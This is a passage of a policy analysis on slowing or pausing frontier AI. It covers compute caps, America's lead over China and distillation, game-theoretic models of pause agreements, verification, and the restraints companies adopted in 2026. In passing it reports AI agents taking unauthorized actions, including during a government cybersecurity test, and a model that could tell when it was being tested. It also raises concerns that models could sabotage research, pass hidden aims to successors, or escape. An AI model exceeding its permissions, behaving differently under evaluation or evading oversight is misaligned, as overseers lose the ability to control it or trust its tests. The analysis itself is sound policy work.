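| 1,000 times | 17 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 times | 22.7 years | 8.4 years | 4 years |

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. If it is 10²⁷ FLOP today and falls by a factor of three each year, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would block such a model for about two years, and the 2025 draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ would block it for a little over six. A cap would have to start near 2 × 10²² FLOP to last ten years, and near 3 × 10¹⁷ to last twenty, an amount 16 H100 chips could reach in under a minute.

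At that rate, no practical fixed cap can hold for decades. Governments could instead cut the cap to a third of its level each year. The draft treaty's upper limit would then fall to its lower one, 10²² FLOP, in about four years, and inspectors would have to monitor training runs that the treaty now exempts. The alternative is to slow the search for better methods, which is why the treaty also restricts research.

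A slowdown is easier to sustain against cheaper methods than a halt, which has to be tightened every year. A freeze on training compute would slow AI progress to about 41% of the default pace at these rates, without ever having to be tightened.

### How far China is behind

Whether the United States can sustain a restraint that China does not share depends partly on the size of its lead. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months. Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely closed the gap, according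 to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk concludes that a US slowdown would threaten this lead less than many people think. They expect that China would continue at about the same rate and eventually get ahead. ChinaTalk also concludes that the United States could therefore regulate AI without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

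This is because Chinese companies benefit from following American ones. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. Its best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies can also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months later, or learn from blog posts, gossip and theft.

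ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI's comparison of public release dates. The author would add about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies usually release theirs quickly.

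The second figure starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation reduces this lead by about 6.5 months, and ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together reduce it by slightly more.

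The 13 months are consistent with effective compute growing about twelvefold a year, since ln 16 / ln 12 is 1.1 years. If AI is advancing faster, with compute growing fivefold and efficiency tenfold a year, the same sixteenfold advantage equals only 8.5 months of growth.

### What happens to the lead if America slows down

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American restraint, one of which limits what companies can use, such as their compute or the AI agents that do their research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a chunk of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last.

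How much of the lead remains after the US cuts its compute depends on how much distillation helps Chinese companies once the gap is smaller. Distillation might always close half of the gap, or it might be worth a fixed amount of compute. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, takes the second approach and compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Both descriptions fit the present gap, but they give different results after a cut. The table illustrates this, based on the institute's figures, and assumes a single lasting cut, after which both countries' compute grows at the same rate.

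| American compute after the cut | Advantage over China | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation closes half the gap | Lead if distillation is worth four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | none |
| A tenth | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | none |

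ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore looks reasonable for a cut of 50% but doubtful for a cut of 90%. It is also weaker for a freeze than for a single cut. If American compute stayed constant while China's doubled every year, the sixteenfold advantage would disappear in four years, even without distillation.

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep developing AI at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose China gains six months from drafting, and American companies hold their models back for six more months. Chinese companies then have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the true gap probably stays the same and might widen. American companies would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this is not pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. Longer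 testing could protect the public from an unsafe release, but not from an accident like the one in July, which involved unreleased models.

The analysis is weakest on the value of distillation, because the institute's estimate relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that the distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed had a very mixed impact, and that most distillation is fairly benign data processing that many models could do. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model.

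Other estimates provide less support than they seem to because they are not independent of each other. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But that think tank grew out of the Institute for Progress, and 80,000 Hours also takes its figure from the institute.

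The general idea that followers depend on leaders has better support. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and that several companies soon followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI lab from distilling other companies' models. Zhang said that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance get ahead, according to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

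American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its latest measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the measures keep working, the American lead should grow. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China less and use up the lead faster.

### Whether the lead is long enough

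Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because unrestrained Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Treasury Secretary Bessent took a stricter view in September, saying that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress.

If Chinese progress does not depend on American progress at all, Amodei's limit holds exactly. A slowdown uses up the lead more gradually than a halt, but either will have delayed American AI by the length of the lead when China catches up. A nine-month lead would allow less delay than the extra year or two Amodei wants, and far less than the decade or more that Kokotajlo thinks human researchers would need.

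Drafting relaxes this limit, because a slower leader also slows its follower. New restrictions on chips may relax it further. Since November 19, an American rule has required a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. For every tenth of this rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute would be a little over a month behind schedule by the end of 2028, so stopping half would cause a delay of five or six months.

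That estimate covers compute, not capability, and depends on how strictly the government enforces the rule. But there are early signs of an effect on models. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

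A longer lead might not persuade anyone to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes meeting people in Washington who wanted the United States to get further ahead so that it could pace comfortably. None could say clearly how far ahead would be enough. Qian thinks they worry about Chinese advantages that matter little in the short term. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into useful compute. If Qian is right, a policy of getting further ahead first could postpone a slowdown indefinitely.

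The American advantage in chips may not last through a long restraint either. If China keeps importing advanced chipmaking machines at the present rate, it could match or nearly match the United States in making AI chips within a decade, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. An American restraint lasting that long would need tighter controls on the machines or an agreement with China.

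### Slowing down ahead of a follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out what drafting means for a country that restrains itself alone. The 18-month model now includes a follower whose speed is

*a* + *δG*,

where *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the capability gap and *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower learns less and less from it as the gap closes, and must rely increasingly on its own research. At constant research speed, it draws level after ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months, where *u* is *δG*/*a* at the time of the halt.

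Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and together they imply that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader. Most of the evidence on distillation shows a weaker dependence. A follower that made all its progress through its own research would catch up in about six months.

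A leading country acting alone can slow down indefinitely without losing its lead, provided it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's model, this minimum is only about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. The leader could therefore use less than 1% of its compute for capability research and still finish first, after 47 months instead of 18, a delay of 29 months. A halt has to end after 12 months and would delay the finish by at most that long.

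More delay can increase risk, because the follower's unrestrained AI could also cause a catastrophe. If both countries race, the chance that either causes one is 80%. The slowest path that keeps the lead lowers it only to 72%, because the follower spends much longer developing dangerous models and nearly catches up. A more moderate slowdown, with 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, lowers it to 41%. A 12-month halt with the freed compute moved to safety lowers it to 29%.

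These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by defending against its AI. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 86% with the moderate slowdown and 94% with the halt. Such high risks under either policy help explain why advocates of a long restraint want China to take part.

### Why an agreement has a clock

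Beijing has so far dismissed the idea of pacing. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that China held up its companies' model releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators prepared rules for generative AI. This delayed the release of models but was not an agreement to stop developing them.

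If the two countries agreed to stop, they could gain much more than either could by stopping alone. In Gan's model, a two-year shared pause with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance falls only from 99% to 79%.

But the agreement gets harder to maintain even while both countries comply. Neither trains more capable models, so the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waits a year before cheating, it has more compute and needs 8.6 months. After two years, it needs only 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a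 violation and respond.

Gan then asks how long such an agreement suits both countries. Each receives 2.5 points if both comply, 1 point if both race, 3.2 points if it cheats without an answer from the other, and 0.6 points if it waits while the other cheats. If one country discovers cheating in time, it restarts its own program, and both end up with the 1 point they would get from racing. Let *q* be the chance of being caught in time. Compliance pays at least as well as cheating if

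2.5 ≥ *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2,

so *q* must be at least 32%. This is enough to deter a country that weighs the expected payoffs, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

Catching a cheat sooner takes more monitoring, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 points by complying instead of racing, so the agreement stops being worthwhile when monitoring costs more than that. Under Gan's cost assumption, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months. The table shows how this date changes with the assumptions.

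| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement suits both countries |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart after discovering cheating | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower also matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

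Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without data to measure them, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, although in the example the original leader could still reach the final milestone first after restarting. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. While compute keeps growing, the same visible gap gives less and less warning, which is a serious problem for a long pause such as the five-year one in Plan A.

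In Gan's model, if both countries also stopped adding compute, the follower would need 12 months to catch up no matter when it began. In practice, better methods could still shorten that time, so a long halt would need limits on research as well as chips, which would give inspectors more to check.

### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three things countries might want to know about each other: where the AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether test results come from the model a developer claims to have tested.

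Locating the chips is the most straightforward task. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. Governments could begin these visits immediately if they granted each other access. Later, chips could carry hardware that reports their location, which would require fewer visits but better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make advanced chips, so tracking would have to start in only a few places.

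Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data center could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could check the record by repeating part of that work in a facility that both countries trust. If the inspectors can account for nearly all of the chips' running time, too little is left for a forbidden training run. Governments could also limit how quickly data flows between groups of chips, so that the chips can run models for users but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Most of these technical methods need years of development, although giving inspectors more physical access can often replace them.

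Research is much harder to verify than chips, which somebody has to manufacture, house and supply with electricity. A better training method may be a few lines of code, and researchers may need only a small experiment to find it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers to be effective, but inspectors cannot count ideas as they can count chips. Interviews would also reveal little about research that AI agents do.

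Better methods also make chips harder to monitor, because smaller groups of them become important. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties for verification, but they think countries could probably verify many agreements, even soon, if they had enough political will.

### Sharing a slowdown or a halt

A shared halt is easier to check at first, because inspectors do not have to judge how fast permitted work is going. But a shared slowdown may survive cheating better. In Gan's model, a leader that used 5% of its compute for capability research would stay ahead even if the follower secretly developed AI at full speed. A leader that had stopped completely would have to discover the cheating and restart before the follower caught up. The follower would have no similar protection if the leader cheated during a slowdown, so China, as the follower, would have less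 reason to accept one than the United States.

If chips and methods keep improving freely, a shared slowdown will probably outlast a shared halt. A halt can last longer only if both countries control chips and research and keep finding the monitoring worthwhile. It could then continue until researchers knew how to proceed safely, whereas a slowdown would give them only until AI reached the dangerous level.

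## What makes a pause meaningful

Countries have not yet agreed to slow or halt AI development together, but AI companies and the US government tried several smaller restraints during 2026. News reports called many of them pauses. AI research continued through all of them, so none was a pause in the strict sense of stopping capability gains. They still show how much AI work can continue under a restraint.

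### The restraints of 2026

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided project by project which work could resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on products for customers.

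Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also decided that month not to release its new GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns.

Anthropic's agents had also taken unauthorized actions, in one case during a British government cybersecurity test. The company stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models,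 and briefly its own, while it added safeguards. Suspending a dangerous test prevents accidents, but the company learns less about the model until testing resumes.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the companies' changes a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

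The US government instead restricted the use of finished models. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration the company reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws. The government lifted the order about three weeks later. DW reports that the order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, so it may have slowed some research, but it did not forbid the company from training better models.

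Anthropic's latest restraints are voluntary, and no incident prompted them. On November 30, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. But smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for part of the delay, though only part (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

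The same announcement included Anthropic's 14-day waiting period after each new frontier model. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the wait is meant to prevent a new model from immediately starting to improve its successor and to give people more time to study the new model.

### How much delay to expect

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much waiting periods would delay two milestones. The earlier milestone is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research, and the later one is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

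| Waiting period after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland describes the assumptions behind the longer wait as generous. The rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid many of the waits by improving its models in small steps. But the proposal would let an agency extend the waits substantially, which could make the delay longer than in the table.

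If a company has to wait before using a new model, it can continue its research with the previous one. It loses only the new model's advantage over the old one, which is small when models improve slowly and large when they improve quickly. Suppose research speed doubles whenever the best available model improves by 6 units. If capabilities rise by 1 unit a month at the default pace, a two-month wait slows progress by about 17%. If they rise by 6 units a month, the same wait halves the pace, to 3 units a month, because researchers are working with a model 6 units behind the best one.

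AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that such a rule has a political advantage. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development can accept it, since they expect it to change very little. The group suggests a much stricter version, in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. That would also delay when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage research or secretly give the next model its own aims.

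### Why stopping one training run achieves so little

Anthropic's six-week delay is three times as long as its waiting period, but Lifland expects it to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. Comparing the delay with the waiting period is also a little unfair, because the delay happens once, while the estimates for the waiting period assume that Anthropic repeats it throughout the automation of AI research.

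Most of the difference comes from the work that continues during the six weeks. A company develops the methods and data for a frontier model before the main training run begins, and tests them in many smaller experiments. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. If Anthropic divides its compute similarly, postponing such a run leaves most of its research untouched, and some of the idle chips can run more experiments. When the run starts in January, it can use any better methods found since November. The next model will then arrive late but be somewhat stronger than it would have been, and work on its successors will have hardly slowed.

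The six-week delay may still be a sacrifice for Anthropic. Mathur reports Amodei's point that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a company's lead. A company can therefore give up much of its lead without delaying dangerous AI by much.

A permanent safeguard can cause more delay than a brief stop. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system needs about 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks. If a company had to monitor all its research this way with a fixed number of chips, it could do about 83% as much research as before. Gan assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of compute, so progress would be about 9% slower. After a little over five months, the total delay would match that of a complete two-week halt. OpenAI monitors only some of its work, so the real slowdown is probably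 smaller, but it lasts as long as the safeguard does.

### Capping compute or requiring proof of safety

A law to slow the research itself could limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, or require a company to present a safety case before each major step. Amodei prefers to block models that pass capability thresholds unless safety has kept up. OpenAI made a similar proposal on the day his second essay appeared, according to Free Press Journal. At the first threshold, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. Lifland disagrees with Amodei and favors compute caps.

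80,000 Hours (2026) compares safety cases to inspections of a skyscraper under construction. The builders can work at any speed, but they must prove that the building is safe before they add more floors. If engineers find a crack in the foundations, work on the upper floors stops until someone repairs it. Similarly, an AI company with good evidence of safety would hardly have to wait, while one with a serious problem would have to wait until it had fixed it.

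In August, the AI Futures Project considered a well-run limit on risk the best possible system. Independent assessors would work inside each company and estimate how much risk its plans would create over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. A company could stay below the maximum by slowing down. It could also choose safer but less efficient designs, monitor its models more closely, or withdraw a model that had misbehaved. A compute cap gives companies no reason to take these other steps. If the cap is a fixed percentage, most of the extra time also comes while AI is still relatively weak, when the group thinks time is less valuable.

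The group's example of a maximum allowable risk is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. With three companies at that limit, the total risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group concedes that the limit is enormous compared with aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It chose 1% because it estimated that the United States could not reduce the risk much further on its own while staying ahead of China.

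By December, the group had published a post titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. The August proposal had already listed several weaknesses. The system depends on competent assessors, companies would press those assessors for favorable judgments, and a hostile government could use the judgments to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is harder to abuse because it applies equally to every company and requires less judgment.

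The evidence that companies would submit may also be unreliable. Astra could often tell when it was being tested, so its good behavior proved little. Mowshowitz doubts that the law could specify a risk report that is hard for companies to game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping a separate policy of its own. 80,000 Hours adds that a checkpoint may come too late, because a model that fails it already exists, and hackers could steal it or it could try to escape.

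Compute is easier to measure, but inspectors would still have to check how companies use it. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. They could not buy AI-generated training data or train on customers' conversations, since either would let the 70% help improve models. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would therefore bear the full expense but share the benefit with its competitors.

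Safety researchers might then avoid working with a company's most advanced methods, because publishing their work would reveal those methods. The group would therefore begin with a safety share of about 5%, allow some exceptions, and raise the share once the rules worked. A government that wanted a temporary pause could instead require companies to use all their compute to serve customers or leave it idle. This would rule out frontier training, although human researchers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

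Compute caps are a better starting point, based on the evidence from 2026. Auditors can examine how a company uses its chips, whereas Astra's testers could not determine whether the model was safe. But governments that start by capping compute would eventually need something like a safety case to decide when it is safe to loosen the cap.

### What a pause has to cover

The restraints of 2026 suggest five tests for a pause, which also apply to a slowdown with the same purpose:

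- It covers the activities that drive AI progress.
- It delays dangerous capabilities and not only releases.
- It binds everyone who could overtake the developers it restrains.
- People use the time for work that lowers the risk.
- It has a workable rule for ending.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is weakest in what it covers. A worldwide cap on training compute has the same problem because data and methods can still improve, as Finke (2026) also notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. By late 2026, a restraint also has to cover the use of AI agents for research.

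*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts regularly revise compute limits to keep up with better methods. They could lower the limit whenever a new model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. They would not have to decide whether any particular model was dangerous, so imperfect tests would do less harm than in a safety case. The paper also stresses that a rule needs both enforcement and verification, because companies may ignore a rule that nobody enforces, and enforcement without inspections encourages secret violations.

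A restraint delays capabilities if the best model inside the company is weaker at the end than it would otherwise have been. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos probably caused little delay, because it restricted access to models that already existed. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers from that model but did not by itself prevent OpenAI from building a better one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* observes that American regulation nonetheless seems to be moving toward such release delays.

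The longer a restraint lasts, the more competitors have time to overtake the companies under it. Given the size of the American lead, a two-month restraint on all leading American companies could work without China, but a five-year one would need China to take part. A company that acts alone can be overtaken much sooner. 80,000 Hours notes that a one-month pause today puts competitors about a month ahead, but that a competitor whose AI did all its research might make as much progress in that month as it would in several months at the present pace.

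Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw. Anthropic once committed to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its models were taking unauthorized actions five months later.

### Stopping and approving the next step

Extra time is most valuable if researchers use it to make AI safer, as Gan's model illustrates. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees is a better sign of a meaningful pause than the length of its delay, although the number of people assigned to a problem is weak evidence of whether they will solve it.

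Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks safe development requires restraint, progress in safety, and the ability to judge how dangerous a given step would be. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once safety is adequate.

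Red-lighting is easier to design than a system for approving new models, because two governments can agree to stop without agreeing on what would make a more capable model safe. To approve models together, they would need an institution that could examine them. Carlsmith thinks it would be difficult to run such an institution without sharing algorithms and other secrets among the participating countries. Governments might refuse to share them, and if they agreed, control of AI development could become more concentrated. The problem would be smaller if security were so poor that rivals already had the secrets.

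Governments could halt development first and postpone these questions until the situation was more secure. Carlsmith warns that this works only if the halt is effective and long. If researchers outside the agreement keep improving their methods, its members may soon have to choose between resuming development and falling behind. They would then need a way to judge new models and have little time to build one. Carlsmith still thinks there is a strong case for creating the ability to stop, because humanity might need it to survive.

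These difficulties are a reason to start preparing the approval process as soon as a pause begins. A government could order a domestic pause in training while it hired assessors, arranged their access to companies and tested their methods on existing models. If it waited until companies were ready to resume, it would have to accept whatever evidence they offered or extend the pause because it was unprepared.

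### Rules for ending a pause

Earlier treaties provide little guidance on when it is safe to resume AI development. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defense, climate and the ozone layer. None of the agreements specified achievements that would end it. Most instead had rules for how a country could leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose. For example, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal after "extraordinary events".

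Finke assumes an agreement among NATO members and China that caps training compute, with some less advanced countries outside it. A condition for raising the cap should track the actual risk, be easy for everyone to verify, leave countries enough control over their own affairs, and have worked before. Finke gives the most weight to tracking the risk and the least to precedent. The table contains Finke's grades for the other three criteria.

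| Condition for loosening the limits | Tracks the risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
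| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

No condition for ending a pause gets the top grade both for tracking the risk and for being easy to verify. A date is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safe, and developers can use the wait to prepare to resume at full speed. An absence of incidents may only mean that the models in use are too weak to cause them. Someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

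Progress in safety comes closest to the real goal, but even a test that seems precise can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful content, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If governments had made the first result their condition for raising the cap, they would have raised it just before learning that the protection had failed.

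Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The restrictions would apply immediately and last five years. A new organization would use that time to propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If countries could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data center took to build.

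This avoids choosing a safety test before anyone has a good one, but it makes what happens if countries can't agree on the conditions very important. If the agreement ends unless every country votes to extend it, a government eager to resume can block the conditions and wait. If it continues unless every country votes to end it, the most cautious government can keep it going indefinitely, which is what opponents of a long pause fear. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of countries could be enough to move to the next phase. That would reduce the power of any single government, though the countries would have to agree on who is in the group before signing.

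The decision is simpler for a domestic pause because one government can change the rule alone. It could set a short limit and require a public decision, with the assessors' reports, for each extension. Companies would know when the next decision was due, and officials could not prolong the pause by failing to act. The government could also allow a small increase in capabilities and wait for the results before allowing another.

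### Five proposals against the five tests

The table applies the tests to the best-known proposals and to Anthropic's existing measures. It assesses the two international proposals as written, although no country has adopted either.

| Proposal | Covers what drives progress | Delays dangerous capabilities | Binds possible rivals | Uses the time to lower risk | Rule for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
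| 2023 open letter | Partly: large training runs, but not most research | Hardly | On paper: all key developers | Yes: shared safety protocols | Weak: at least six months, with no safety condition |
| Anthropic's measures | Partly: one training run, and research use of each new model for 14 days | By days or weeks | No | Yes: staff and resources for safety | Clear, but Anthropic decides |
| 60–90-day wait in law | Partly: research with the newest models | By about 2 to 5 months | American companies only | Permits safety work but doesn't require it | Clear: a date that an agency can extend |
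| Plan A | Yes | By about ten years | Yes, if the United States, China and most other countries join | Yes: years of alignment research | Partial: evidence of safety, without an agreed test |
| 2025 draft agreement | Mostly: training, chips and research, with weaker control of existing models | For as long as it holds | Yes, if the same countries join | Yes: safety research with existing models | Partial: several conditions, without a date |

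The 2023 letter contained many of the right demands, but nobody had to comply, and six months was too short to disrupt most companies' plans. A six-month pause would cover far more progress today, but the letter's terms would not restrict research by AI agents.

Anthropic's measures do well on how the time is used but poorly on slowing rivals, because the company controls only its own conduct. A legal waiting period would also bind its American competitors and cause more delay. Neither requires anything from China, but both are too short for that to be their main weakness. A waiting period would work better with a cap on research compute and a required share for safety. The cap would slow research that doesn't depend on the newest model, and the required share would prevent companies from using the wait only to prepare their next improvement.

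Plan A and the draft agreement could provide years of delay because they cover far more activity and developers. They also depend on the difficult process that Carlsmith calls green-lighting. Plan A needs it sooner because it allows capabilities to rise again after a short pause. The draft agreement can postpone it for much longer, but if the agreement's conditions cannot be met, governments will eventually have to choose between keeping the halt and resuming without the evidence they wanted.

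A measure can fail some of the tests and still be useful preparation. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait partly because it will give the company practice at pacing. The AI Futures Project also wants companies and the government to try stronger restraints, starting with a requirement to spend 5 to 20% of compute on transparent safety research. Such a trial would show whether auditors can track how compute is used and whether publication keeps companies honest, before a government has to rely on either in an emergency.
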